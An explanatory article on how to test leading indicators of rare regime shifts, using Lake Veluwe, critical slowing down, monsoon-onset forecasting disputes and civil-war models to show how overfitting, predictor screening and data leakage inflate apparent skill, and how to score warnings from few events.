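# Testing leading indicators of rare regime shifts on data they have not seen

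## What is a leading indicator of a regime shift, and what counts as testing one?

A regime shift is an abrupt, lasting move of a system from one state of behaviour to another. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) list savannahs that fill with bushes, lakes that go from clear to turbid, and ocean populations that jump together to new levels. Researchers also apply the idea to the climate and to financial markets. A leading indicator is a quantity whose current value its proponents take as a signal of a later shift. Because shifts are rare, researchers usually build an indicator from a few past events and then judge it on those same events. An indicator can pass that test and still be useless for the next event, so a claim that one works means little until the reader knows how its proponents tested it.

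Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is a well-documented case. It was created by land reclamation in 1957 and averages only 1.5 metres deep. In its early years, meadows of stoneworts (large algae that grow like water plants) grew on the bottom, which was visible throughout the lake even in summer. Waste-water plants and farm streams then raised its phosphorus load. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the plant-dominated state disappeared in the late 1960s at more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. By the early 1970s blooms of cyanobacteria had replaced it. In 1979 the lake's managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams to about 1 gram per square metre a year. The blooms declined promptly, but the water stayed murky. The plants returned only at less than 0.10 milligrams per litre,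 half the level at which they had disappeared. The whole lake was clear again only from 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream, a fish that stirs up mud as it feeds.

Ecologists use the term hysteresis for this gap between the phosphorus level at which a lake turns turbid and the lower level at which it clears again. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) attributes it to feedbacks that hold each state in place. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, waves and fish stir up the bare sediment, and the tiny animals that graze on algae have nowhere to hide from fish. In clear water, plants hold the sediment down and take up nutrients. Over a middle range of phosphorus levels, either state can persist, and which one a lake is in depends on its history.

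An abrupt change in a record does not prove that two such states exist. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* gives five criteria for calling a regime shift a critical transition, meaning that the system crossed a true threshold: the shift is abrupt, positive feedbacks drive it, it follows a gradual change in conditions, the system's readings cluster around two values, and the way back differs from the way out. Lake Veluwe fits these criteria well. Researchers dispute whether shallow lakes in general do, although *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* treats them as the canonical case for warnings of this kind. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) pooled data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first showed on simulated data that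 three diagnostic tests could detect the presence or absence of alternative states. The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states, and once the researchers averaged several years of readings, the amount of algae followed the nutrient level along a single line. These results do not overturn the Veluwe record, which covers one lake over thirty years, but they mean that researchers cannot assume a lake picked at random has a threshold. The report *Global Tipping Points* (2023) requires independent evidence that a system can tip before anyone reads its fluctuations as a warning.

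### Three causes of a shift

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides the causes of regime shifts into three types. In the first, a condition changes slowly until the system's current state ceases to exist. The textbook example is phosphorus in a lake. Past a critical load, called a bifurcation point, the lake has no clear-water state to return to, and a tiny further increase in phosphorus produces a large change.

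A random disturbance can do the same while the old state still exists. Every stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which the system returns to that state, and a large enough disturbance moves the system out of it. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* describes how cutting the water plants may flip a lake whose nutrient load lies between the two critical values. The disturbance can also come from outside the system, as when a pathogen struck the dense sea urchin populations that had kept algae off coral reefs, and the reefs became overgrown.

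The remaining cause is the speed of change alone. Suppose a system closes a gap to its resting level at a rate m, and changing conditions move this resting level at a steady speed r. The system then trails behind by r/m. It tips if this lag exceeds the distance from which it can recover, even though a stable state was available at every moment. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. They moved the parameters smoothly between the same two settings at slightly different speeds. The temperature returned to its equilibrium after a detour when the speed parameter was 0.18 per year, but never returned when it was 0.19.

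### Critical slowing down

Most leading indicators of regime shifts rest on the theory of critical slowing down, which holds that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a bifurcation. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a ball in a well. As the walls flatten, the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge.

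The simplest model of it is a single line:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its resting level, a is the share of that distance that remains after one time step, and the noise is a new random shock at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues derive the model in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* by setting a = exp(λΔt), where λ is the recovery rate, which is negative for a stable state, and Δt is the length of a step. At the bifurcation λ reaches zero, so a reaches 1.

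Both standard indicators follow in a few steps. The new shock is independent of the current state, so the variance V of x has to satisfy V = a²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(1 − a²)

The covariance between one reading and the next is aV. Dividing it by the variance V gives the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation of each reading with the one before it), which is therefore a. As a approaches 1, so does the autocorrelation, and the variance grows without limit.

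If s = 1, the variance is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, when a = 0.5, and 1/0.19, or about 5.26, when a = 0.9. The shocks are the same size, but the variance is about four times as large with the higher a because each shock takes longer to fade. Half of a shock is gone after one step when a is 0.5, but only after six or seven steps when a is 0.9.

Real systems and richer models follow the formula less closely. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population far from its threshold and then close to it. The correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091. With s held fixed, the formula predicts that this rise in correlation would make the standard deviation about one and a half times as large. In the simulation it grew nearly sixfold, so most of the increase must have come from something other than a. Dakos and colleagues note that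 variance also responds to changes in the outside forcing, which is why analysts like to see both indicators rise together. Looking for a joint rise can still mislead. Boettner and Boers (2022) point out in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise* that the standard indicators assume white noise, meaning shocks that are uncorrelated over time. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance may not rise before a bifurcation.

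In practice, an analyst removes the long-run trend from a record, slides a window along what remains, computes the variance and autocorrelation in each window, and checks whether they rise. The rise is the signal, and their levels are much less informative. Removing the trend alters the measured autocorrelation, and noise can tip a real system well before a reaches 1, so Global Tipping Points warns that the method usually cannot give the distance to the threshold. The signal is also not specific to abrupt shifts, since Dakos and colleagues report that systems slow down before smooth, reversible transitions too.

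Only the first of the three causes, the slow loss of a stable state, should reliably produce this signal. In the model, this happens as rising phosphorus pushes a towards 1. A random push comes from the noise term. One unusually large shock throws x out of the basin while a stays the same, so there is nothing to measure beforehand. When conditions change too fast, the resting level moves away from the system, and again a need not change. Ashwin and colleagues concluded that there is no reason to expect methods built for bifurcations to work in either case. Dakos and colleagues think that change that is too fast could also give some warning. This is close to the view of Ashwin and colleagues, who had already allowed an exception for steady drift, where the problem becomes an ordinary bifurcation if one measures from the moving resting level.

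The causes can also combine. A lake close to its critical load needs only a small push, so an indicator may correctly register growing fragility even when a storm triggers the shift. But a shift caused by a push alone is still a miss for anyone who relied on the indicator, even if the theory explains why there was no warning. Whether slowing down distinguishes systems that shift from systems that do not is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

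### Five kinds of test, from weakest to strongest

Suppose an ecologist proposes that rising autocorrelation in algae readings is a warning that a lake will turn turbid. She can start by fitting the indicator to past events, taking lakes that she knows turned and finding the rise in the years before. This is weak support, because she chose the variable, the window length and the method of removing the trend already knowing the outcome. With enough such choices, she will find something that rises before almost any event.

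Cross-validation is a stronger test. The researcher leaves out one lake, sets the warning threshold on the others, scores the lake she left out, and repeats this for each lake. A rule that worked only because of one event will do badly. But the omitted lake is never quite new, because she has already seen all the lakes and those in the same region share their weather.

In a hindcast on a held-out period, an analyst sets the rule with data up to, say, 1990, and then forecasts each later year using only what was on record before it. This is closer to real use because it follows the order of time. However, she may already know how those later years went, and if she adjusts the rule after a poor score and tries again, she is fitting it to the held-out years too.

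A blind test of a frozen rule prevents a researcher from adjusting the rule to fit the test data. Before anyone opens the data, she writes down the variable, the window, the threshold, the lead time (the interval between warning and event) and the scoring method. Someone else then applies the rule to records she has not seen, including records from lakes that never underwent a regime shift. The way that person chose the records could still bias the result.

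The strongest test is a real-time forecast, published before the outcome is known, because no information from the future can influence it. The drawback is that the outcome of a forecast about a rare shift may not be known for decades.

The Veluwe study gives a small example of the difference between the lower steps. Nobody had surveyed the lake's plants and mussels properly in the 1960s, so Ibelings and colleagues estimated them from counts of the water birds that eat them. The fitted equations reproduced 98% of the variation for the plant-eaters and 90% for the mussel-eaters. They then compared the equations' estimates with actual counts in two adjacent lakes and reported that the two agreed. This out-of-sample comparison is better evidence than the fit alone, but the adjacent lakes resemble Lake Veluwe, and the estimates for the 1960s remain unchecked.

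Most published indicators have undergone only the weaker kinds of test. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had applied early warnings to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported positive results, only 3.4% reported negative ones, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the studies examined a shift that the researchers already knew about, and because journals favour positive results.

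### Scoring warnings

When the outcome is yes or no, four counts describe how well an indicator performed. The numbers here come from an invented test on 100 lakes, 10 of which turned turbid.

| | Shift followed | No shift followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 hits | 18 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 2 misses | 72 correct silences |

The hit rate is the share of shifts that a warning preceded, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a shift in which the indicator gave a warning, 18 out of 90, or 20%. It is easy to confuse with the "false alarm ratio" that weather forecasters also use, which is the share of warnings that prove wrong, here 18 out of 26, or 69%. Someone who has just received a warning needs to know the share of warnings that prove right, 8 out of 26, or 31%. This share depends on the base rate and drops quickly when shifts are rarer than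 one in ten, as a later section shows.

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so neither means much alone. A study confined to systems that did shift can fill only the left-hand column, so it yields a hit rate but no false alarm rate. This is a further reason to discount the 67.8%, because Dakos and colleagues count a study as "positive" if it identified a warning. Filling the right-hand column requires negative cases, which are systems or periods in which the shift did not happen.

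### Explained variance and predictive skill

For outcomes on a scale, such as a temperature or a concentration, researchers often report explained variance:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the fitted model) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Both sums use the data that the researchers fitted the model to. For an ordinary least-squares line, R² lies between 0 and 1, and it never falls when the analyst adds another predictor, even a column of random numbers. This matters a good deal in small samples. Ibelings and colleagues regressed the murkiness of Lake Veluwe on plant cover and on mussel density over eight years, and obtained R² values of 0.64 and 0.16. With eight data points, a random predictor reaches about 0.14 on average, so the mussel figure is close to what chance would produce.

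R² also depends on which cases are included. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, phosphorus accounted for 44% of the variation in algae across single-year readings from all 902 lakes, and for 83% across five-year averages. But only 99 lakes had five years of data, and phosphorus already accounted for 70% of the variation in single-year readings from those 99. About two-thirds of the apparent gain therefore came from the change of lakes and a third from the averaging. Davidson and colleagues do compare the two measures on the same lakes, and their argument depends only on the smaller gain. All of these figures describe fit, so none measures how well anyone could forecast next year's algae in a lake outside the sample.

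Predictive skill does measure that. The usual score compares the mean squared error (MSE) of the forecasts with that of a simple reference, both on unseen data:

skill = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(reference)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the reference scores 0. If the reference has an error of 4 and the forecast an error of 3, the skill is 0.25. If the forecast has an error of 5, the skill is −0.25, and the user would have done better with the reference. A least-squares fit cannot score below zero on the data used to fit it, because predicting the average is always one of the possible fits. A forecast can score below zero because its author set the coefficients before the outcomes arrived.

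The measured skill of a forecast can depend heavily on the reference, as the one-line model shows. With a = 0.9, the best possible forecast of the next reading is 0.9 times the current one, and its mean squared error is s². Its skill is 0.81 against the long-run average, whose error is the full variance of 5.26s². Its skill is only 0.05 against the rule that the next reading will equal the current one, whose error is 1.05s². With a = 0.5, both skills are 0.25. So as a system slows, any sensible forecast scores better against the long-run average while improving less on repeating the last reading.

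## Why can an indicator explain past shifts well and still fail to predict?

A model fitted to past shifts will match them to some extent even if its predictors are worthless. For worthless predictors, simple formulas give both how closely the model will match past shifts and how much the fitting will worsen later forecasts.

Suppose an analyst has records of 12 past shifts and wants to predict how large the next one will be. She has five measurements from before each shift, all of which are in fact random numbers, and she fits the sizes of the shifts to them by least squares. Once she has subtracted the average size, the 12 outcomes can vary in 11 independent directions, and each predictor lets the fit match them along one more direction. Noise spreads evenly over the directions on average, so with k useless predictors and n cases

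expected R² = k/(n − 1)

The value here is 5/11, or 0.45. The same formula gives 0.14 for a random predictor in the eight years of data from Lake Veluwe.

On new cases the fit does harm. Each of the five coefficients ought to be zero, but each has a value that happened to suit the noise in the 12 cases, and so it adds an error of its own to every forecast. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the mean squared error of the forecasts is (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) times the error of simply predicting the average of the past cases. The skill against that average is therefore

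expected skill = 1 − (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) = −k/(n − k − 2)

With 12 cases and five predictors, this is −5/5, or −1.0. The model appears to explain almost half of the variation, but its squared errors on new cases are twice those of a forecast that ignores the measurements.

| Past cases | Useless predictors | Expected R² | Expected skill on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.27 | −0.43 |
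| 12 | 5 | 0.45 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.73 | −4.00 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With 100 cases the five predictors are almost harmless, but people who study rare shifts seldom have 100 cases.

The same problem affects real predictors. Suppose the five measurements truly account for half of the variation in the size of shifts. With 12 cases, the fitted R² would average about 0.70. But estimating five coefficients from so few cases doubles the squared error of the forecasts, which cancels the predictors' advantage and leaves an expected skill of zero. So a model can fail on new data even when its predictors matter, because there were too few cases to estimate their coefficients accurately.

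Many studies report an adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors in the model and averages zero when all of them are useless. The correction covers only the predictors in the final model, not the ones the analyst tried and dropped, which are often the bigger problem.

### Screening

Screening means picking predictors from many candidates because they correlate with the outcome. If an analyst tests 100 independent, useless candidates at the 5% significance level, each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. About five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With 12 cases, a candidate needs a correlation of about 0.58 to pass, so each one that passes would seem to explain at least a third of the variation by itself.

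*Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (DelSole, 2010), a lecture on seasonal forecasting, quotes the meteorologist Gilbert Walker using this reasoning in 1914, when he was looking for predictors of the Indian monsoon. The usual correction is to test each candidate at a stricter significance level. For 100 candidates, a level of roughly 0.05% each keeps the chance of any false pass at 5%. With 40 years of data, this raises the necessary correlation from about 0.31 to about 0.52, so many weak but real predictors will fail too.

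The correction also requires knowing how many candidates there were. Climate forecasters often correlate rainfall with temperature or pressure at every point on a map, then average over the regions where the correlation is high. Neighbouring points carry much the same information, so the number of points overstates the number of candidates. DelSole estimated that seven atmospheric variables, for April alone, amount to about 505 independent series, of which about 25 would pass at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (2014) describes a larger search, for quantities that predict how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and reports that chance could explain all 41,741 relationships in the search.

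Screening predictors can select data errors as well as lucky correlations, because an error can produce a higher correlation than any valid predictor. In a 2002 study of monsoon rainfall by DelSole and Jagadish Shukla, winter temperature in northern Europe looked like the most useful predictor. Their *Corrigendum* explains that they had accidentally used temperatures from the winter after the monsoon.

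### Why cross-validation can miss it

Cross-validation often fails to expose a predictor that fits past data only by chance. In *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening* (2009), DelSole and Shukla screened random numbers, built regression models from the ones that correlated best, and obtained apparent skill in cross-validation.

In a lecture, DelSole generated 200 random series and kept the one that best matched Indian monsoon rainfall over 57 years, with a correlation of 0.38. He then cross-validated this series, leaving out one year at a time, but the result was still biased towards a strong correlation. Removing one year in 57 barely changes the fitted line, and he had chosen the series using all 57 years, so each omitted year had already influenced the choice of predictor.

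DelSole obtained the same result with real measurements. He correlated the rainfall with sea surface temperatures across the oceans, once for January to March and once for April to June, and condensed each map of correlations into a single predictor. From 1950 to 1989, the two predictors gave an R² of 0.74. The adjusted R² was still 0.72, because it corrected only for the two predictors and not for all the map points used to build them. Cross-validation was also encouraging. But in the years 1990–2006, which he had withheld, the correlation between forecast and outcome was −0.12. In a related exercise, he replaced the sea temperatures with randomly chosen temperature fields, and the resulting maps still accounted for 28 to 32% of the variation in rainfall, compared with 39% for the real map.

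*Pitfalls of cross validation* (Tippett, 2010) describes a forecasting scheme that someone had proposed. Its designers took 40 runs of a climate model, kept the most skilful runs, extracted the main patterns from them and kept the most skilful patterns. Cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.84 between forecasts and observations. When Tippett put random numbers through the same procedure 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.8, so the selection alone could have produced almost all of the 0.84.

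Joel Michaelsen measured this inflation in 1987, in forecasts of sea temperature in the North Pacific. He found that artificial skill, the part of the measured skill that would disappear in real forecasts, grew with each choice the forecaster based on the data. Operational forecasts can be affected too. DelSole concluded that, after allowing for screening, the records of some were consistent with no skill, and gave the Indian weather service's rainfall forecasts as an example. In 2021 the service switched to combining several models, and India's Ministry of Earth Sciences says accuracy has improved markedly since then.

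### Selection inside every fold

The remedy is to repeat the whole search for predictors in each fold of the cross-validation. The analyst sets some years aside, screens the candidates using only the remaining years, fits the model to those years, and forecasts the years she set aside. For the next fold, she discards her chosen predictors and screens again from the start. She may well end up with different predictors each time, which is fine because the cross-validation now tests her procedure for finding predictors, and she will rely on that procedure when she makes a real forecast.

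Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*, ran both versions on the same data. They used records for 1981–2014 to predict March–May rainfall in the drylands of Somalia, northern Kenya and eastern Ethiopia one to three months ahead. Their four methods were ridge and lasso regression (linear regressions that shrink the coefficients towards zero), random forests, and a small neural network. They compared the results with hindcasts from a dynamical model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere and ocean, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

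In the conventional version, they first chose the ocean temperatures, winds and climate indices that correlated with rainfall over all 34 years, then cross-validated. Their score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, combines the correlation, the average bias and the size of the year-to-year swings. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and −0.41 for always predicting the average. At one month's lead, the best statistical models scored 0.27 for March, 0.30 for April and 0.60 for May. At two and three months, ridge and lasso consistently beat the dynamical model.

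When the team moved the selection inside the folds, the ranking reversed and all four methods did worse than the dynamical model. Correlations with observed rainfall had often exceeded 0.4 for the best models, but now rarely exceeded 0.2 and were sometimes negative. The forecasts stayed close to the average and missed nearly all the extreme years, the ones that matter for drought relief. Deman and colleagues also found that the patches of ocean that correlated with rainfall moved when they changed the period slightly, as one would expect if the correlations were coincidences.

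Ridge and lasso are standard protections against overfitting, and they had seemed to do best in the conventional version. But shrinking the coefficients cannot undo a selection of predictors that has already used the test years. Still, the poor scores do not prove that these rains are unpredictable from such data. With five folds and 34 years, each model had about 27 years to learn from, and Deman and colleagues do not want the result to discourage further attempts.

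Moving the selection inside the folds does not always lower the measured skill so much. When Tippett did this with forecasts of rainfall in the Philippines, the skill changed most in places where it was low to begin with. He also warns that an analyst who cross-validates 20 models and reports the best score has used the test data to choose. Even if all 20 models have the same true skill and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will be above that true skill. Tippett therefore recommends three sets of data: one to estimate the coefficients, another to choose among the models, and an untouched third to measure the skill of the chosen model.

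Even correct cross-validation can produce a misleading correlation. If the rainfall forecast for each omitted year is the average of the other years, leaving out a wetter year lowers the forecast, so the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is exactly −1. A negative cross-validated correlation may therefore just mean that the model has no predictive skill.

With only a few events, an analyst may be unable to split the data three ways, but can restrict the search beforehand instead. DelSole suggests choosing candidate predictors on physical grounds, or limiting them to perhaps a tenth of the number of independent cases. With 12 past shifts, that limit would allow one predictor.

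### The dispute over monsoon onset

The Indian summer monsoon brings an abrupt change of state every year, so it offers many more test cases than most regime shifts, although the change lasts only a season. In *Tipping elements of the Indian monsoon*, Stolbova, Surovyatkina and colleagues (2016) treated the monsoon's arrival as a critical transition and looked for the rise in variance that should precede such a transition in theory. They found that fluctuations in air temperature grew most in two regions, the Eastern Ghats in India and northern Pakistan, which they called tipping elements.

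Stolbova and colleagues used the variance only to choose the regions. The forecast extends the spring warming trend in northern Pakistan until it reaches the temperature at which the monsoon usually arrives in the Eastern Ghats. They estimated that temperature from the previous 14 years. They ran this rule for each year from 1965 to 2015, with 5 May as the issue date, and counted a forecast as correct if the monsoon arrived within seven days of the predicted date, which it did in 73% of years. They claimed to predict the onset two weeks earlier than existing methods.

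Gerd Bürger, a climate researcher at the University of Potsdam, objected that the scheme had been designed and scored on the same years. His objection was partly accepted in an erratum of June 2017, which credits him and two anonymous reviewers with pointing out the bias and adds further statistical tests. The revised analysis included a test on 2005–2015 after calibration on 1965–2004, and the correlation between predicted and actual dates in the test years was 0.62.

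In *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, Bürger (2019) objected that predicting the average date every year is correct 75% of the time under the same seven-day rule, a figure from the original paper's own supplement. He also argued that the 0.62 correlation depended on the choice of test period. Over the longer record he found a correlation of only 0.24, though he had to read the dates off the published graphs because the original team had not given him their data. For comparison, he cited reported correlations of 0.78 for the Indian weather service's statistical forecasts and 0.70 for a dynamical model.

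The comparison of 0.24 with 0.78 is less decisive than it looks. The weather service predicts the onset in Kerala, on the south-west coast, and its 0.78 comes from only 11 years (1997–2007), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.94. The interval for the 0.24, based on 43 years, is about −0.06 to 0.50. The service had also screened its predictors on data up to 2000, so it had used four of its 11 test years to choose them. Bürger thought the true figure was probably not much lower, and considered the dynamical model's 0.70 more reliable. The tie with the constant date is stronger evidence against the tipping-element scheme, because both predictions are for the same place and years.

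The original team's closest thing to a reply is a series of forecasts that one member, Elena Surovyatkina, says she has issued in real time. *The Breakthrough in Forecasting of Monsoon Onset and Withdrawal* (Surovyatkina, 2025) lists those for central India from 2016 to 2024. Each gives a window for the monsoon onset, usually nine days long, about 40 days ahead. In all nine years, the observed onset, which she sometimes gives as a range of dates, falls at least partly within the window. The best fixed nine-day window, chosen with hindsight, would have matched the onset in six of those years. The midpoints of her forecasts correlate with those of the observed dates at about 0.90.

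This record would be impressive if someone else had scored it, but Surovyatkina dates the onset herself, using a rule based on temperature and humidity that differs from the weather service's. In 2024 the service declared that the monsoon had reached the state of Telangana between 6 and 10 June. On *Elena Surovyatkina's Monsoon Page* (2024) she puts the onset in the west of the state at 26 June, within her forecast window of 20 to 28 June. By the service's dates, her forecast was at least ten days late. She answers that the early rains were not the true monsoon, because a dry spell followed. She may be right for a farmer deciding when to sow, but a forecaster should not decide afterwards when the event happened.

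The weather service's own forecasts for Kerala have a clearer record. *Southwest monsoon likely to set in over Kerala on May 26* (Business Today, 2026) lists the forecast and actual onset dates for 2020–2025, which differ by one to four days. The forecasts' skill relative to always predicting 1 June, the normal date, is 0.58. The correlation between forecast and actual dates is 0.75, close to the 0.78 from the earlier test. For 2026 the service forecast 26 May, but the monsoon arrived on 4 June, according to Vikaspedia's *South West Monsoon Updates*. Including this nine-day miss lowers the skill over the seven years to 0.02 and the correlation to 0.49. Seven years are too few to tell whether the forecasts were unlucky in 2026 or lucky before then.

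Bürger wanted researchers to compare all the methods under one strict protocol, with a clear definition of onset and fully independent test data. Newer work has moved in this direction. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) defines onset by its usefulness to farmers and reports that AI weather models predict it weeks ahead on out-of-sample data. The results informed a government programme that sent onset forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025.

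### Significant variables that predict little

Even without overfitting or screening, a variable can have a real and highly significant effect and still be almost useless for prediction. Statistical significance depends on the number of cases as well as the strength of the relationship. In a data set with 6,000 cases, a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance alone would rarely produce it, yet it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation.

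Civil war research uses data sets of this kind, with one row for each country in each period. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, examined two of the field's most influential models, one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the other by James Fearon and David Laitin. They found that statistically significant variables often added little to the models' predictions. They argued that the field had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where a war would start. Meanwhile, governments and international bodies had used such models to guide policy. Ward and colleagues wanted researchers to make out-of-sample prediction a normal part of judging these models.

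The Collier–Hoeffler and Fearon–Laitin models have some predictive skill. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, divided the data for each into four folds and measured how often the model ranked a case where war broke out above one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The Collier–Hoeffler model scored 0.81 and the Fearon–Laitin model 0.74. These scores may be somewhat too high, because Kindel shuffled the cases before dividing them, so neighbouring periods from the same country could fall on both sides of the split. He also described the models' predictions as strikingly poor even on the data used to fit them. Both findings can be true because a model can rank countries sensibly while giving even the most dangerous ones a low probability of war.

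Models built to forecast can lose little accuracy on new data. Ward et al. (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, present a monthly model that forecasts conflict six months ahead and accounts for each country's neighbours and social setting. They report that its forecasts were about as accurate as its fit to the previous ten years.

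## How can an indicator be tested when only a handful of shifts are on record?

With only a handful of shifts on record, nobody can measure an indicator's hit rate precisely. An analyst can still avoid inflating it, mostly through choices she makes before seeing any scores.

She begins by writing down what counts as a shift, how to date its start, and how soon after a warning it must come for the warning to count as a hit. A different definition can turn a miss into a hit, as the dispute over the 2024 monsoon in Telangana showed. In *Seizure prediction*, a review of attempts to forecast epileptic seizures, Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues point out that allowing a longer window after the warning makes a prediction more likely to come true, even if the predictor is worthless. If shifts strike at random in 2% of years, a warning that allows ten years for the shift to arrive will come true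 by luck 18% of the time, and one that allows thirty years will do so 45% of the time.

Researchers also need to choose the scoring method in advance. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* (2024) compared two approaches on one database of patients. The best model that raised yes-or-no alarms beat chance in 12.5% of patients, while the best that gave a running estimate of risk did so in 50%. A researcher who tried both and reported only the second would make the models look much more successful.

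Next, the analyst divides the data into a part for building the rule and a part for testing it, but she should not assign rows at random. A lake that turned turbid in 1970 may supply dozens of monthly rows from the years before, and if those rows are split between the two parts, a model can score well just by identifying the lake. Kindel's shuffled civil-war data had this weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list this problem among eight types of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model before the test. One of their examples is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue samples, but had samples from the same patients in both parts of the data.

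How to split the data into training and test sets depends on what the indicator is supposed to do. If it is supposed to work in new lakes, all the data from any one lake must go in the same set. If it is supposed to work in the future, the analyst develops it on data up to a chosen date and tests it only on what came later. Seizure researchers call this second kind of test "pseudo-prospective", and *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* (2024) distinguishes it from both random splits and real-time tests.

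Splitting the data at a date can still leak information from the test period into training. Suppose the rule warns of a shift within the next five years, and training ends in 1990. The outcome for the 1988 row depends on events up to 1993, some of which fall in the test period. A forecaster in 1990 could have used rows only up to 1985, because the five years had not yet passed for later rows. So the gap between the last training row and the first test row must be at least as long as the warning window.

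A longer gap between training and test data helps when neighbouring readings resemble each other. In a simple model of critical slowing down, readings k steps apart have a correlation of aᵏ, where a is the correlation between adjacent readings. With a = 0.5, this falls below 0.1 after four steps, but with a = 0.9 it takes 22. Because a rises as a threshold approaches, a gap that is long enough far from the threshold may be too short close to it. Longer gaps also leave less data to work with, and an analyst with 60 years of annual readings may not be able to leave out 22 of them.

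Each figure in a backtest should be the version available on the forecast date, because revised figures can contain information from later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest on the restated earnings would credit an indicator with spotting trouble that no investor could have seen in the accounts at the time. Revised economic data create the same problem for recession indicators. An analyst can also introduce later information by removing the trend with an average that includes years after each reading.

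Finally, the analyst needs negative cases, where no shift occurred, to measure false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* reports that earlier tests had largely overlooked false alarms. For a lake indicator, the negative cases might be lakes that received the same phosphorus and stayed clear. She should pick them by a rule that ignores how calm their records look, because favoring calm records would make the false-alarm rate too low.

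If there are no real records of systems that were not approaching a shift, a researcher can simulate some. *Quantifying Limits* fits two models to the same record, one in which the system is stable and one in which it is approaching a bifurcation, and generates 500 artificial records from each. The share of the stable model's records that set off the indicator is the false-alarm rate, and the share of the other model's records that do so is the hit rate. Both rates depend on how accurate the models are, and neither model covers a shift caused by a sudden external shock.

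### Reusing a short record

In an expanding-window test, the analyst fits the rule to the data up to some date, forecasts the next year, adds that year to the training data, and repeats. The early forecasts rely on very little training data. If she needs two shifts to set a threshold, a record with five leaves only three for testing. The test also uses only one history, so if all five shifts happened during the same long warming trend, it cannot show whether the indicator would work without one.

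A leave-one-event-out test is a form of cross-validation that uses all five shifts. The analyst omits one whole shift at a time, together with the years around it and some of the negative cases, then fits the rule to the rest and scores it on what she omitted. The result shows whether the five shifts are similar enough for any four to serve as a guide to the fifth. The drawback is that it does not show what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because the rule scored on a shift in 1970 was fitted to shifts in 1990 and 2010. The five results are also not independent, since any two of the rules share three of their four training events.

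### What five hits are worth

Suppose the indicator gave a warning before all five shifts. If its true hit rate is h and the shifts are independent, the probability of five hits is h⁵. This equals 5% when

h = 0.05^(1/5) = 0.55

If an indicator has caught all five shifts on record, the 95% lower bound on its hit rate is about 0.55. An indicator that misses 45% of shifts would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

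| Hits | 95% lower bound on the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.34 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 of 29 | 0.90 |

Even these bounds overstate the evidence if the shifts are related. For example, five neighbouring lakes that turned turbid in the same hot summer may provide little more evidence than one lake.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the indicator gave no warning in any of 30 cases without a shift, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, most warnings of a rare event would be false.

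Take a shift with a base rate of 2% a year, and an indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 years there will be about 20 years with a shift and 980 without. The indicator gives a warning in 16 of the 20 and in 98 of the 980. Of its 114 warnings, 16 are right, or 14%. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

share of warnings that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

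Raising the hit rate to 100% would only lift the share of warnings that are right to 17%. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. An analyst would need about 180 negative cases with no false alarms to show that the rate was this low.

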